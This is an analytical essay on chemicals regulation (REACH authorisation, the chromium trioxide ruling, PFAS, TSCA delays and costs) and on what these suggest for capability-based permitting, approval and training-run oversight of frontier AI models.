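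Refusals are hard to interpret because a company that expects one can withdraw its application first. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), a list updated in March, records three authorisation decisions and five withdrawals for the plasticiser DEHP. Some of the companies that withdrew may simply have stopped needing DEHP. The list also records a refusal in 2022 for two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red. CDX, a regulatory news service, also mentions refused or withdrawn applications for certain uses of chromium trioxide.

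The Commission had authorised the pigments in 2016. Sweden challenged that decision and won in 2019. The Commission appealed, lost again, and then refused the permit. *Media reaction* (2021), a statement by the environmental law group ClientEarth, explains that the appeal was the first time the EU's highest court had considered how to judge whether safer alternatives are available. The case was a warning about the much larger application for chromium trioxide.

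### The chromium trioxide case

Workshops use chromium trioxide to give metal and plastic parts a hard or corrosion-resistant surface. It contains hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. In 2015, a group of suppliers applied to keep selling it after its sunset date in September 2017. Under REACH, a supplier's authorisation covers any customer that follows its conditions, so a small plating shop could avoid the cost of its own application.

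The Commission granted the authorisation for chromium trioxide at the end of 2020. The European Parliament took the Commission to court, and on 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of the decision (Case C-144/21), as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reported. The annulled parts covered functional chrome plating, surface treatment in aerospace and in "various industry sectors" (including construction, cars and general engineering), and the mixing of chromium trioxide for those uses.

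The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) describes three main clarifications in the ruling:

- An application must describe each use precisely enough for officials to tell whether alternatives exist, leaving only negligible uncertainty.
- Where relevant, the applicant must justify both the functions it needs from the substance and the level of performance. A company that says it needs corrosion resistance, for example, also has to say how much and why.
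- Exposure data must represent all the sites that the application covers. If a site has no measurements, the application must show that its working conditions and protective measures are sufficiently similar to those at the measured sites.

Even an industry-side account, Compliance & Risks' *Serious Concerns Voiced Regarding the Decision to Withdraw Hexavalent Chrome REACH Authorizations* (2023), attributed the result to safety data that fell far short of expectations. Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and ChemSec, blamed the Commission more than the suppliers. In an open letter, ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, they said the decision resulted from a lenient policy dating from the start of authorisation.

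The requirement for representative data shows why suppliers find it difficult to vouch for their customers. Suppose 1,000 workshops use a substance, and the supplier has measurements from 30, all within the limit. Even if it chose the 30 at random, the results are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with this share of workshops exceeding the limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

That would be about 95 workshops. These numbers are invented, but real samples can be less representative, because a workshop with poor ventilation has little reason to invite someone to measure its air. The supplier also cannot make the other 970 workshops install better equipment.

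The same problem affects the evidence on alternatives. A supplier may know that chrome plating resists wear, but the customer knows how much wear a particular part has to withstand. The supplier also has a reason to describe its customers' needs broadly, because a narrower description means fewer sales.

The ruling still allows shared applications. The Commission says applicants can group products with similar functions and performance requirements if an inspector can tell which products belong to each group. It also encourages users with the same process and similar exposure controls to apply together. An application fails if it relies on a single description so broad that nobody can check it against a particular workshop.

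### After the annulment

The court left the authorisation in effect for a year so that the Commission could make a new decision, but the Commission missed that deadline. From 20 April 2024, the original application legally counted as pending again, so customers could keep using chromium trioxide, but the conditions and monitoring duties in the annulled authorisation no longer applied. The ruling that the permit was too generous therefore left users with fewer duties under REACH, although workplace safety law still protected their staff. The Commission notes that in an earlier case of this kind, the permit holder voluntarily kept at least some of the conditions.

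The Commission also found 12 other pending applications deficient, mostly because they did not properly justify the performance the applicants needed. Two industry groups had already asked to renew the old authorisation, but there was no longer anything to renew, so their requests became new applications. These had missed the original deadline and gave users no right to continue while waiting for a decision. If the Commission refused the suppliers' original application, a workshop would have to stop until it had its own permit.

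Many workshops therefore applied individually. ECHA received about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI). CIRS Group attributes the severe backlog to the individual applications that followed the ruling. The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission's delays in October 2024. In its reply, reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation*, the Commission denied being lenient towards applicants and pointed first to the growing number of applications.

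The resulting permit decisions have become narrow. In April 2026, for example, the Commission allowed a single French company to use chromium trioxide to etch small plastic items for the cosmetics sector before plating them (European Commission, 2026). The permit lasts until 1 July 2030. Officials reviewing such applications can examine actual working conditions. In another company's case, RAC objected to manual tasks and to respirators that nobody had tested for fit, and recommended extra conditions. But the EU cannot easily give every plating shop this much attention.

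The Commission has concluded that authorisation no longer suits these substances. In September 2023 it asked ECHA to prepare a restriction. ECHA's proposal of April 2025 would ban the use of chromium(VI) compounds except in six categories, such as plating on metal and on plastic. Companies in those categories would have to keep worker exposure and emissions below set limits. Doyle explains that the main source of data was information from about 30% of the EU companies that use the substances.

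SEAC agreed a draft opinion on the proposed restriction of hexavalent chromium in June 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). If the Commission adopts the restriction, it will remove the substances from the authorisation list. Suppliers will then no longer have to vouch for their customers, and each workshop will have to meet a numerical limit that an inspector can check. Workshops will also no longer have to show that they lack an alternative, so they may have less reason to look for one.

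### Bisphenols and other similar substances

When regulators act against one substance, manufacturers often look for a replacement with a similar structure because it will work in much the same way. The replacement may also cause similar harm, a problem chemists call "regrettable substitution".

Bisphenol A is the standard example. ECHA put it on the Candidate List in 2017 because it can harm reproduction. The EU banned it from till receipts in 2020, and some paper makers switched to bisphenol S, which ECHA added to the list in 2023 for reproductive harm and hormone disruption. ECHA added bisphenol AF in February 2026. Bureau Veritas' *Two New SVHC Under REACH* (2026), a notice from a testing company, gives its possible uses as plastics, polycarbonate and rubber. These only partly overlap with bisphenol A's uses, so the listing does not prove that companies replaced bisphenol A with it. But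 regulators took nine years to list these three, far longer than a chemist needs to propose another related compound.

Regulating chemicals as a group removes the advantage of switching to a related chemical that isn't listed. The Commission did this in a small way in April 2024, when it told ECHA to include barium chromate in the chromium restriction. Barium chromate was not on the authorisation list, but it was a potential regrettable substitute for the chromium compounds that were.

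The hard part of banning chemicals by group is deciding which ones to include. ECHA's 2024 study of aromatic brominated flame retardants, which Doyle summarises, found large differences within one chemical family. Some members are mixed into a plastic and can escape from it, while others bond to the plastic and stay there unless it breaks down. A ban on the whole family would cover both types. A ban on only those that can escape could push manufacturers towards organophosphates, some of which may also be regrettable alternatives.

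The proposed restriction on PFAS is the largest test of regulating by group. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed it in 2023, and it covers more than 10,000 substances. Their main argument is that all PFAS either persist or break down into products that do. Toxicity varies within the group, and nobody has measured it for most of the substances. The five countries argue that continued releases will keep raising exposure, and that removing the chemicals afterwards is impractical.

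In March 2026 ECHA published RAC's final opinion and SEAC's draft. Both supported an EU-wide PFAS restriction with specific exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026). SEAC took comments until 25 May before preparing its final opinion. The Commission and the member states still have to decide on the restriction.

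Regulating by group saves repeated work on similar substances, but the PFAS case has still created a great deal of work, because each industry can ask for an exemption and the committees have had to consider many separate uses. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* warns that the workloads of RAC and SEAC increasingly exceed sustainable levels.

### Essential uses and the abandoned revision

In its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, the Commission proposed to extend the approach of Article 68(2) to hormone disruptors and to substances that persist and accumulate. It said it would consider other hazard classes, including substances that damage the immune or nervous system. It also planned to protect professional users, such as painters and cleaners, in the same way as consumers.

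Such bans would have allowed exceptions for "essential uses". The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under guidance that the Commission issued in April 2024, a use of one of the most harmful substances is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
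2. No acceptable alternative exists.

The essential-use test differs from the existing authorisation test, which compares benefits with risks. The French company's plated cosmetics items passed the existing test because the Commission found that the benefits outweighed the risk and that no suitable alternative existed. They would probably fail the essential-use test, since society can function without them. Chrome plating on an aircraft's landing gear would be much more likely to pass.

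The Commission postponed its revision of REACH several times, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), environment commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a revision. Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying that reopening the law "would not be helpful" when industry needed certainty.

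The Commission still plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do with the agreement of member states' representatives and without a full vote in Parliament. It could use this route to ask for more data on low-volume substances. But registration for polymers and changes to the authorisation procedure appear to be ruled out. Judging from the text of the regulation, extending hazard-based bans also appears to be ruled out, because Article 68(2) itself names the hazard classes it covers and amending an annex cannot change that.

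Industry groups supported the decision and environmental groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Commission members met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times. The count suggests unequal access, though it does not show which meetings influenced anyone. Roswall said the PFAS restriction could still come by the end of 2026.

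### Arguments for and against hazard-based bans

Supporters of bans based on hazard class argue mainly that exposure is often too hard to measure or control. A regulator cannot visit every home where someone uses a glue, and the earlier findings on data sheets suggest that many users will never see the instructions. Such a ban also covers people who are exposed to the same substance through several products. The argument is stronger for substances that persist in the environment, because a regulator who underestimates exposure cannot correct the mistake by stopping production later.

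Speed is another advantage, but the record is mixed. Article 68(2) avoids a long dispute over exposure, whereas ordinary restrictions can be slow. HEJSupport's *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action*, a civil society statement, criticises delays to many planned restrictions. But authorisation, which also starts from hazard, produced the chromium backlog. A list of hazards is quick to apply only if few companies ask for exceptions or the law gives a simple rule for deciding them.

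Opponents reply that a hazard-based ban can end a use that harms nobody, such as one in a sealed process. A broad ban can also cost a lot for each life saved in some uses, as the asbestos figures showed. And a ban can move a hazard elsewhere. A finished chrome tap contains metallic chromium and almost none of the hexavalent form, so a company outside the EU can plate the tap with chromium trioxide and sell it in Europe without an authorisation. Workers outside the EU may then be exposed instead of European workers.

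The case for hazard-based bans is strongest where exposure is widespread, hard to reverse or beyond the control of anyone the regulator can inspect. Where a chemical is used only in a few large, well-monitored plants, exposure limits will usually control the risk at lower cost. The essential-use test would help with uses between these extremes, but officials would have to decide what society needs, and companies will dispute almost every decision.

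### A permit based on what a model can do

The AI counterpart of a hazard class would be a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A permit based on capability might work like the REACH procedure. These parallels are inferences.

| REACH | AI models |
|---|---|
| Registration: the company supplies safety data | The developer evaluates the model, as European law already requires for the most capable ones |
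| Candidate List: the properties meet a hazard criterion | Test results cross a line that the regulator has set in advance |
| Authorisation: the company justifies particular uses | The developer justifies particular forms of access, such as a service for vetted laboratories |
| Restriction: one rule for every company | A limit that applies to all models with the capability |

This arrangement would use training compute only to decide which models need testing. A tested model would need a permit if it had a dangerous skill, regardless of its size. Because developers would then have a reason to run tests that miss dangerous skills, the regulator or an independent laboratory would have to run the decisive tests, or at least repeat them.

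Regrettable substitution would also happen faster than in chemistry. A developer could withdraw a banned model and release a slightly different version within weeks, and anyone with the weights could fine-tune and rename it. A ban should therefore cover any model that has the dangerous capability. Banning every descendant of one model would be simpler, but it would include small versions that had lost the capability, much as a ban on a whole family of flame retardants includes those that don't leach out of the plastic.

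The question about alternatives also applies well to AI. A company that sells a mathematics tutor does not need a model that can help design a pathogen. A regulator could ask whether a model without that ability would serve the same customers. A vaccine laboratory may need that ability, in which case the permit could limit who has access.

### Lessons from drug approval

Proposals for AI permits usually borrow more from medicine than from chemicals law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trial evidence before a company may sell a new drug. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an essay by a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines such "approval regulation" as a regulator's combined powers to require a company to run experiments on its product and to decide from the results whether the company may market it.

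A regulator's veto alone would be an ordinary entry barrier. Combined with required experiments, the veto makes drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would. Companies also have a reason to cooperate over the long term, because they earn the most from their newest drugs and so will need the regulator's approval repeatedly. Leading AI developers are in a similar position because they also depend on frequent new products.

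Carpenter identifies conditions that make approval feasible for drugs and may be missing in AI.

| Condition | For drugs | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | One molecule or device | Inexpensive adaptation creates many variants, and models may help produce new models |
| A known company | A sponsor files the application and answers for it | Developers, modifiers and deployers may all affect the risk |
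| Known harms | Doctors know most possible side effects and can estimate their probability | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
| Visible development | Concealing trials is difficult | A regulator may not detect a training run |

The product to be reviewed is hard to define. Under too broad a definition, reviewers have to spread their attention over a great many models and may miss the dangerous one, while under too narrow a definition that model may never reach them. Drug trials also depend on statistics from large numbers of comparable patients taking the same substance, and tests of constantly changing models do not produce such statistics.

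Carpenter suggests that regulators could still approve models by using a standard set of evaluations and adapting it to new variants. He thinks approval would be easier if high costs left only a few developers. He also suggests that governments could introduce parts of the system gradually and reverse them if they worked badly. However, a government that can reverse a rule may still be unable to reverse a model's release. Under REACH, applicants cannot use the adequate-control route for persistent substances, and regulators have a similar reason to be strictest before a developer publishes a model's weights.

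Two research institutes disagree about where approval should take place. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, proposes requiring approval for the underlying model and again for high-risk applications. It compares these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Developers would have to notify the regulator of large training runs and undergo outside audits before approval. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts and that high compliance costs may favour large companies.

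The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's approach translates best to applications, where a reviewer can test whether a product works for its purpose. For base models, it questions whether anyone can identify all the possible harms in advance, and suggests that financial regulation may offer a better pattern. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency, but describes approval before sale as potentially the strongest form of intervention, because the FDA loses much of its influence once a product is on the market.

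The chromium ruling supports the earlier case for judging dangerous capabilities in the model and fairness in each use. A developer that sought approval for its model "for use in various sectors" would be vouching for hospitals and employers it has never seen, as the chromium suppliers did for plating shops. It can provide much better evidence about whether the model helps with weapons and whether the safeguards on its own servers work.

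### Blocking a training run

Approval before sale would come too late for a danger that arises inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Drug law also requires a company to get permission earlier, before it tests an unapproved drug on people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something comparable for AI in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would let the government block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

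David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls its regulator or uses the rules to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company proposes rules for the company's own market. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which both want stronger regulation, also warn that approval can favour established companies. AI Now adds that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose fees pay for its reviews.

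But Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too, and it would not burden a start-up with a small model if the duties applied only to the few developers near the frontier. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if leading companies wrote the tests or supplied most of the evaluators. Even if the objection is right, somebody would still have to judge whether a particular training run is dangerous.

A law that lets officials block training should state clearly whether training may proceed while they decide. Under REACH, companies that applied in time may keep using a substance during the review, and the chromium users have done so for years. Under the amended TSCA, the maker of a new chemical has to wait. Applied to AI, the European rule would let training finish before the decision, while the American rule could delay a harmless project indefinitely if the regulator lacked staff. A fixed review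 period, with extensions only for stated reasons, would limit both problems. It would also require a regulator that can evaluate a frontier model in weeks, and ECHA's committees have never had to work that fast.

### Practices banned by the AI Act

The EU already bans some AI outright, but Article 5 of the AI Act applies to practices and contains no list of forbidden models. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. As adopted in 2024, it covered eight practices:

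- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
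- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

Most of these bans apply both to companies that sell a system for a banned practice and to those that use it. An employer that uses a webcam and a general-purpose model to judge whether its staff look bored would probably break the ban on inferring emotions. The model's developer normally would not, and other customers could keep using the same model. Article 5 resembles a restriction on particular uses in chemicals law, except that legislators decided in advance that the practices were unacceptable, and no one can apply for a permit.

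Such a ban works best when an organisation carries out the practice repeatedly and leaves evidence of it, as a police force does when it installs cameras. It does much less to stop one person from secretly using a capability once to cause great harm. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is already breaking the criminal law, and another ban would be unlikely to stop them. For that kind of harm, the AI Act relies on the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks and on the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model after release.

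## Enforcement, costs and results

When the last REACH deadline for existing substances passed in May 2018, 13,620 companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. In the ten years after Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA finished risk evaluations of 22 chemicals, about two a year, going by the lists in Beveridge & Diamond's mid-2026 review. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a registration contains a company's own assessment, which varies in quality and which officials may never examine closely, while an EPA evaluation is an official finding that has to hold up in court. Still, one would expect a large gap, since thousands of producers can write far more assessments in a decade than one regulator can.

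### What registration cost companies

The most detailed cost figures concern the 2013 deadline, which covered existing substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the total at €459 million for 2,998 substances. The estimate comes from CSES, a consultancy that surveyed companies for the Commission. It includes ECHA's fees, consultants, staff time and payments to other companies for data. Testing and information cost €101 million, or 22% of the total. Safety data sheets cost slightly more, and the registration process accounted for the rest.

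The average cost was about €153,000 per substance and €69,000 per registrant, but individual costs ranged from €543 to €666,000, depending on how much data already existed and how many companies shared the cost. Most companies absorbed the cost, and about a fifth raised their prices.

Before REACH passed, the Commission forecast that it would cost between €2.8 billion over 11 years and €5.2 billion over 15. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, initially forecast €20 billion to €30 billion, according to the campaign group ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019). The cost of meeting the 2013 deadline was within the Commission's range for that deadline. That figure excludes the other two deadlines and all later restrictions and permits, so it isn't enough to determine the total cost. But for Cefic's lower forecast to be right, the excluded costs would have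 to be more than 40 times the cost of the 2013 deadline.

Registration costs more per tonne for companies that sell little of a substance, because much of the cost is fixed. At the 2013 average, a company selling 1,000 tonnes a year paid €69 per tonne of one year's sales, and a company selling 100 tonnes paid €690. Small and medium-sized firms filed 1,731 (19%) of the 9,030 registrations for the 2013 deadline, according to ECHA. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) show another 32,515 registrations for the final deadline, which covered 1 to 100 tonnes a year. Many firms may not have known that the law applied to them. In the CSES survey, 28% of industry associations said that most companies were unaware of their responsibilities.

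### Withdrawn substances and research

Some producers stopped selling a substance instead of registering it. The 2018 review reports that almost a third of all companies surveyed said a withdrawal caused by registration costs had affected them, and that about 16% of downstream users had lost a substance from a supplier. The share was highest among formulators, at 32%, compared with 5% of end users. The withdrawn substances were mainly speciality chemicals with small volumes and low profit margins.

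Two-thirds of the affected companies researched alternatives, and a third changed their manufacturing process. This counts as innovation in a survey, but some of it only replaced what had already worked. The Commission found no evidence of a major loss across the EU. That is probably right for products already on sale, but a survey of existing companies cannot detect new products that nobody tried to develop.

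REACH also encouraged companies to replace hazardous substances. About 39% of companies had received requests from customers to remove substances of very high concern from their products. But another consultancy, Milieu, found that 35% of companies had switched to a chemical that later turned out to be of concern too. Relocation seems to have been less common than industry feared. About 4% of suppliers whose products contained substances of very high concern said they had moved away from production in the EU, and 9% said they had stopped using the substance.

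### Estimates of the health benefits

Officials can add up the costs of REACH from invoices, but they have to estimate its benefits from the illnesses it prevented. The 2018 review collects several of these estimates.

| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years | A scenario from 2003, prepared with help from the World Bank and the World Health Organization | It is a forecast from before REACH existed |
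| Some 1.4 million cancer deaths avoided, now and in future | Reduced exposure to 13 carcinogens since 1995 | It covers all EU chemicals law and starts 12 years before REACH |
| Savings of €1.8 billion to €2.1 billion from less skin disease and asthma at work, 2004 to 2013 | Figures from Germany and the UK | Technology and a smaller industrial workforce also reduced cases |
| About €10 of benefit for each €1 spent on registering substances between 1 and 10 tonnes | An assumption that each substance found to be a health hazard leads to one less case of disease a year, with a similar assumption for rivers | The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions |
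| More than €380 million a year from nine restrictions, which cost about €170 million a year | ECHA's sums from the case prepared for each restriction | It includes only effects that somebody could express in money |

The estimate for restrictions is the most convincing because each restriction starts from a particular product and a known harm. But about nine-tenths of the €380 million total comes from one restriction, the EU's limit on chromium(VI) in leather goods, which has applied since 2015. Chromium(VI) can cause a lasting skin allergy. The Commission expected the limit to prevent about 10,800 new allergies a year and to let 1.3 million people who already had the allergy wear leather safely. It valued these benefits at €350 million a year. Most of the other eight restrictions therefore have benefits that nobody has valued in money. For two persistent chemicals, for example, the experts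 calculated only the cost of keeping each kilogram out of the environment, which was €464 for one and €1,649 for the other.

A later study, ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions*, estimates the health benefits of restrictions at around €2.1 billion a year and their overall benefits at at least four times the costs. Even if that ratio is too high, restrictions as a group have probably been worth their cost. This does not show that registration has been too, since it imposes costs on far more companies and protects people only if somebody acts on the data.

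Some evidence suggests that companies did act. In the CSES survey, 53% said REACH had led them to improve their risk management, most often with protective equipment or new safety instructions. Companies also classified more substances as dangerous. Consultants compared 7,709 substances listed in both a 2005 and a 2016 database and found that self-classifications for causing cancer had risen by 2,043, to almost four times the original number. A separate EU law on classification changed during the same period, so not all of the increase can be attributed to REACH.

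Permits provide a more direct measure. The Commission had proposed a general workplace limit for chromium(VI) of 0.025 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The early REACH authorisations set limits of 0.001 to 0.002, 13 to 25 times as strict. If companies kept to those limits, their workers were better protected. However, the court case over chromium trioxide later removed the permit conditions from many workshops.

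### Why health statistics cannot compare the two laws

A difference in cancer rates between Europe and the United States can't simply be credited to REACH or TSCA. Cancers caused by chemicals can take decades to appear, so many of today's cases come from exposures that predate REACH and the 2016 amendments to TSCA. Workplace, air, water and product laws also affect exposure, as does the movement of factories to other countries, and cancer rates also depend on smoking, diet and medical care.

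The wide uncertainty in estimates of deaths is also a problem. The 2018 review cites an estimate that exposure to carcinogens at work caused between 57,700 and 106,500 cancer deaths in the EU in 2012. If REACH eventually prevented a tenth of them, a share invented for illustration, it would save roughly 5,800 to 10,700 lives a year. That would be a major success, but it would be hard to see in the totals because the high and low estimates differ by 48,800.

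The two systems also affect each other. An American company that exports to Europe has to supply the data REACH requires, and its American customers can read much of it in ECHA's public database. Some of REACH's benefit may therefore appear in American health statistics, which would make the two laws look more alike than they are.

Narrower comparisons would be more informative. Researchers could measure one substance in the blood or air of similar workers before and after a restriction, or compare substances that companies had to register by 2010 with those they had until 2018 to register. Such studies could establish whether a particular duty reduced exposure, though not whether the law as a whole worked.

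### EPA's missed deadlines

EPA began its first ten evaluations under the amended TSCA in December 2016 and finished them between June 2020 and January 2021. The legal deadline was June 2020. In December 2019 it designated 20 more chemicals as high priorities, which required it to evaluate them by mid-2023 at the latest. It missed that deadline for all 20. Community groups sued, and the resulting consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) required EPA to complete 11 of the evaluations in 2026. It published the one on 1,2-dichloroethane in May. The other ten are due by 31 December, and by the end of June EPA had published complete drafts for only three of them.

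An evaluation does not restrict anything by itself, and the rules that should follow it are also late. EPA made the forecasts in the last column in mid-2026.

| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Next step due, without extensions | EPA's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBCD, a flame retardant | September 2020 | Proposed rule, September 2021 | September 2026 |
| 1-Bromopropane, a solvent | August 2020 | Final rule, August 2022 | August 2026 |
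| N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent | December 2020 | Final rule, December 2022 | July 2026 |
| Pigment Violet 29 | January 2021 | Final rule, January 2023 | July 2026 |
| Asbestos still in place from past uses | December 2024 | Proposed rule, December 2025 | June 2027 |

The law allows extensions of up to two years, but the first four rules would be late even with the full two years. EPA has completed rules for five of the first ten chemicals, but none is secure. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the methylene chloride rule in the East Fork case. In mid-2026, the chrysotile asbestos rule was before the same court, and EPA was reconsidering parts of the rules on trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride.

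New chemicals also wait longer than lawmakers intended. The backlog fell only slightly, from just over 580 submissions in January 2026 to 571 in June. At that rate, clearing it would take well over a decade, although a regulator will always have some current cases.

### Bad design, too few staff or a change of government

EPA began missing its deadlines under the first Trump administration and has continued to miss them under Biden and the second Trump administration, so a change of president can't be the main cause. TSCA makes EPA responsible for the whole evaluation of an existing chemical. The agency has to gather the evidence, estimate exposure from every use it includes and defend the result against companies that know the product better. A sympathetic president and a larger staff would make this design problem less severe but wouldn't eliminate it.

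The new-chemical reviews support the same conclusion. The current administration wants faster approvals, yet *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPA found only 16 submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk between the administration's start and mid-November 2025. Officials with very different views of regulation have reached similar results, most likely because of the legal test and how little data companies must submit.

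Changes of administration have had more effect on the rules that follow an evaluation. EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether to judge a chemical as a whole or each of its uses separately, and it is now rewriting rules it issued in 2024. Companies have to decide whether to buy equipment to comply with a rule that may not last, and those that comply early may lose money to competitors that wait.

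Staff shortages are partly a political choice. EPA's budget request for 2027 would cut the equivalent of 61 full-time posts from its TSCA work, and a House committee recommended about $0.8 billion less than in 2026 for the much larger EPA account that includes this work. The agency also depends on fees from chemical companies. Manufacturers of a high-priority chemical together pay about $4.3 million for its evaluation, with the first half due within 180 days after EPA publishes the final scope. In December 2024 EPA designated five more high-priority chemicals, worth about $21 million in fees, but by the end of June 2026 it had not published a final scope for any of them, which also delayed the fees.

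EPA's power to charge these fees was due to end on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law extended it only to 11 December (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). An agency cannot easily recruit toxicologists for a three-year evaluation when the fees that help pay them may end within weeks.

The effect of a backlog depends on what the law allows while people wait.

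| Pending decision | What happens meanwhile | Who mainly bears the delay |
|---|---|---|
| REACH check of a registration | The company keeps selling | Anyone exposed because the data were wrong |
| TSCA review of a new chemical | The company may not start | The company and its customers |
| TSCA evaluation of an existing chemical | Sales continue | Workers, consumers and neighbours |
| AI Act inquiry into a released model | The model normally stays available | Users and other people the model affects |

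Companies complain about the new-chemical queue because they lose sales while they wait. People affected by the other delays often don't know a decision is pending, so they put less pressure on the regulator. The community groups that sued EPA are an exception. EPA completed 12 evaluations between September 2024 and May 2026, after completing none for more than three and a half years. The lawsuit may have helped, though work on most of those chemicals had started long before it.

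### Imported chemicals

A duty on producers is harder to enforce when the producer is abroad. REACH therefore makes the importer responsible for registration, or lets the foreign manufacturer appoint a representative in the EU. These representatives filed 2,086 registrations for the 2013 deadline, almost a quarter of the total.

National inspectors who checked imports in 2024 found that 7% of registrations for substances imported on their own broke the rules, compared with 32% for substances in mixtures, the news service Chemycal reported. An importer of a pure solvent knows what it contains, but an importer of paint has to register each ingredient that reaches a tonne a year, and the foreign supplier may treat the recipe as a trade secret. The inspectors may have concentrated on suspicious shipments, so neither rate necessarily applies to all imports.

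EPA has also focused on imports. In June 2026 it announced a case against Wego Chemical Group, a New York supplier that it accuses of importing chemicals from China and elsewhere without filing the required reports. The company could face penalties of millions of dollars.

AI models cross borders more easily than chemicals do. The AI Act requires most model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but a European software firm can download a foreign model and build it into a product without telling its customers. This resembles importing a chemical mixture, and regulators should expect more violations among models embedded this way than among those that well-known developers sell under their own names.

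### Simplification in Brussels and deadlock in Washington

In July 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying several chemicals laws. It forecast that industry would save at least €363 million a year, according to its press release, which the Norwegian legal database Europalov reproduces in *Forenkling av visse krav og prosedyrer for kjemiske produkter*. That would average about €12,500 a year for each of the sector's 29,000 companies. The Commission was forecasting the effects of its own proposal, and the figure does not subtract any harm from weaker or later protection.

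Parliament adopted a compromise on 22 October 2026 that was less ambitious than the Commission's proposal, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026), so the savings may be smaller. EU ministers gave final approval on 19 November. The package changes the rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, but not the main duties of REACH. Companies can supply more product information digitally, and revised labelling rules will apply from 2030 instead of 2028, as The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported. Cosmetics makers also get more time to withdraw products that contain certain hazardous substances.

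The delay is the clearest harm to the public, because people will wait longer for better warnings on the products they buy. Digital information could help with the outdated data sheets that inspectors found, provided that workers can open it where they use the product. The Commission presented the package alongside a proposal to strengthen ECHA's finances. These proposals, and the decision to abandon the full revision of REACH, suggest that the Commission wants to make the existing system cheaper to run without asking producers for much more data.

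In early 2026, House and Senate Republicans circulated drafts that would have renewed EPA's fees and changed other parts of TSCA. Industry wanted Congress to clarify the test for new chemicals, while environmental groups and unions wanted no substantive changes. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, arguing that this would put children at greater risk, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached, and Democrats then won both chambers. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change the law's substance.

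Linking the fees to the amendments gave each side a reason to delay money that the agency needed whether or not the law was amended. A legislature that creates an AI regulator could avoid this by setting a funding schedule that is independent of debates over the regulator's powers.

### When federal law overrides the states

TSCA limits state regulation of a chemical in two stages. Once EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states generally may not introduce new restrictions on the uses and risks within that scope. This pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when the deadline for the evaluation passes, whichever comes first. A longer-lasting override applies once EPA finds no unreasonable risk or its final rule takes effect, but only for the uses and risks EPA considered.

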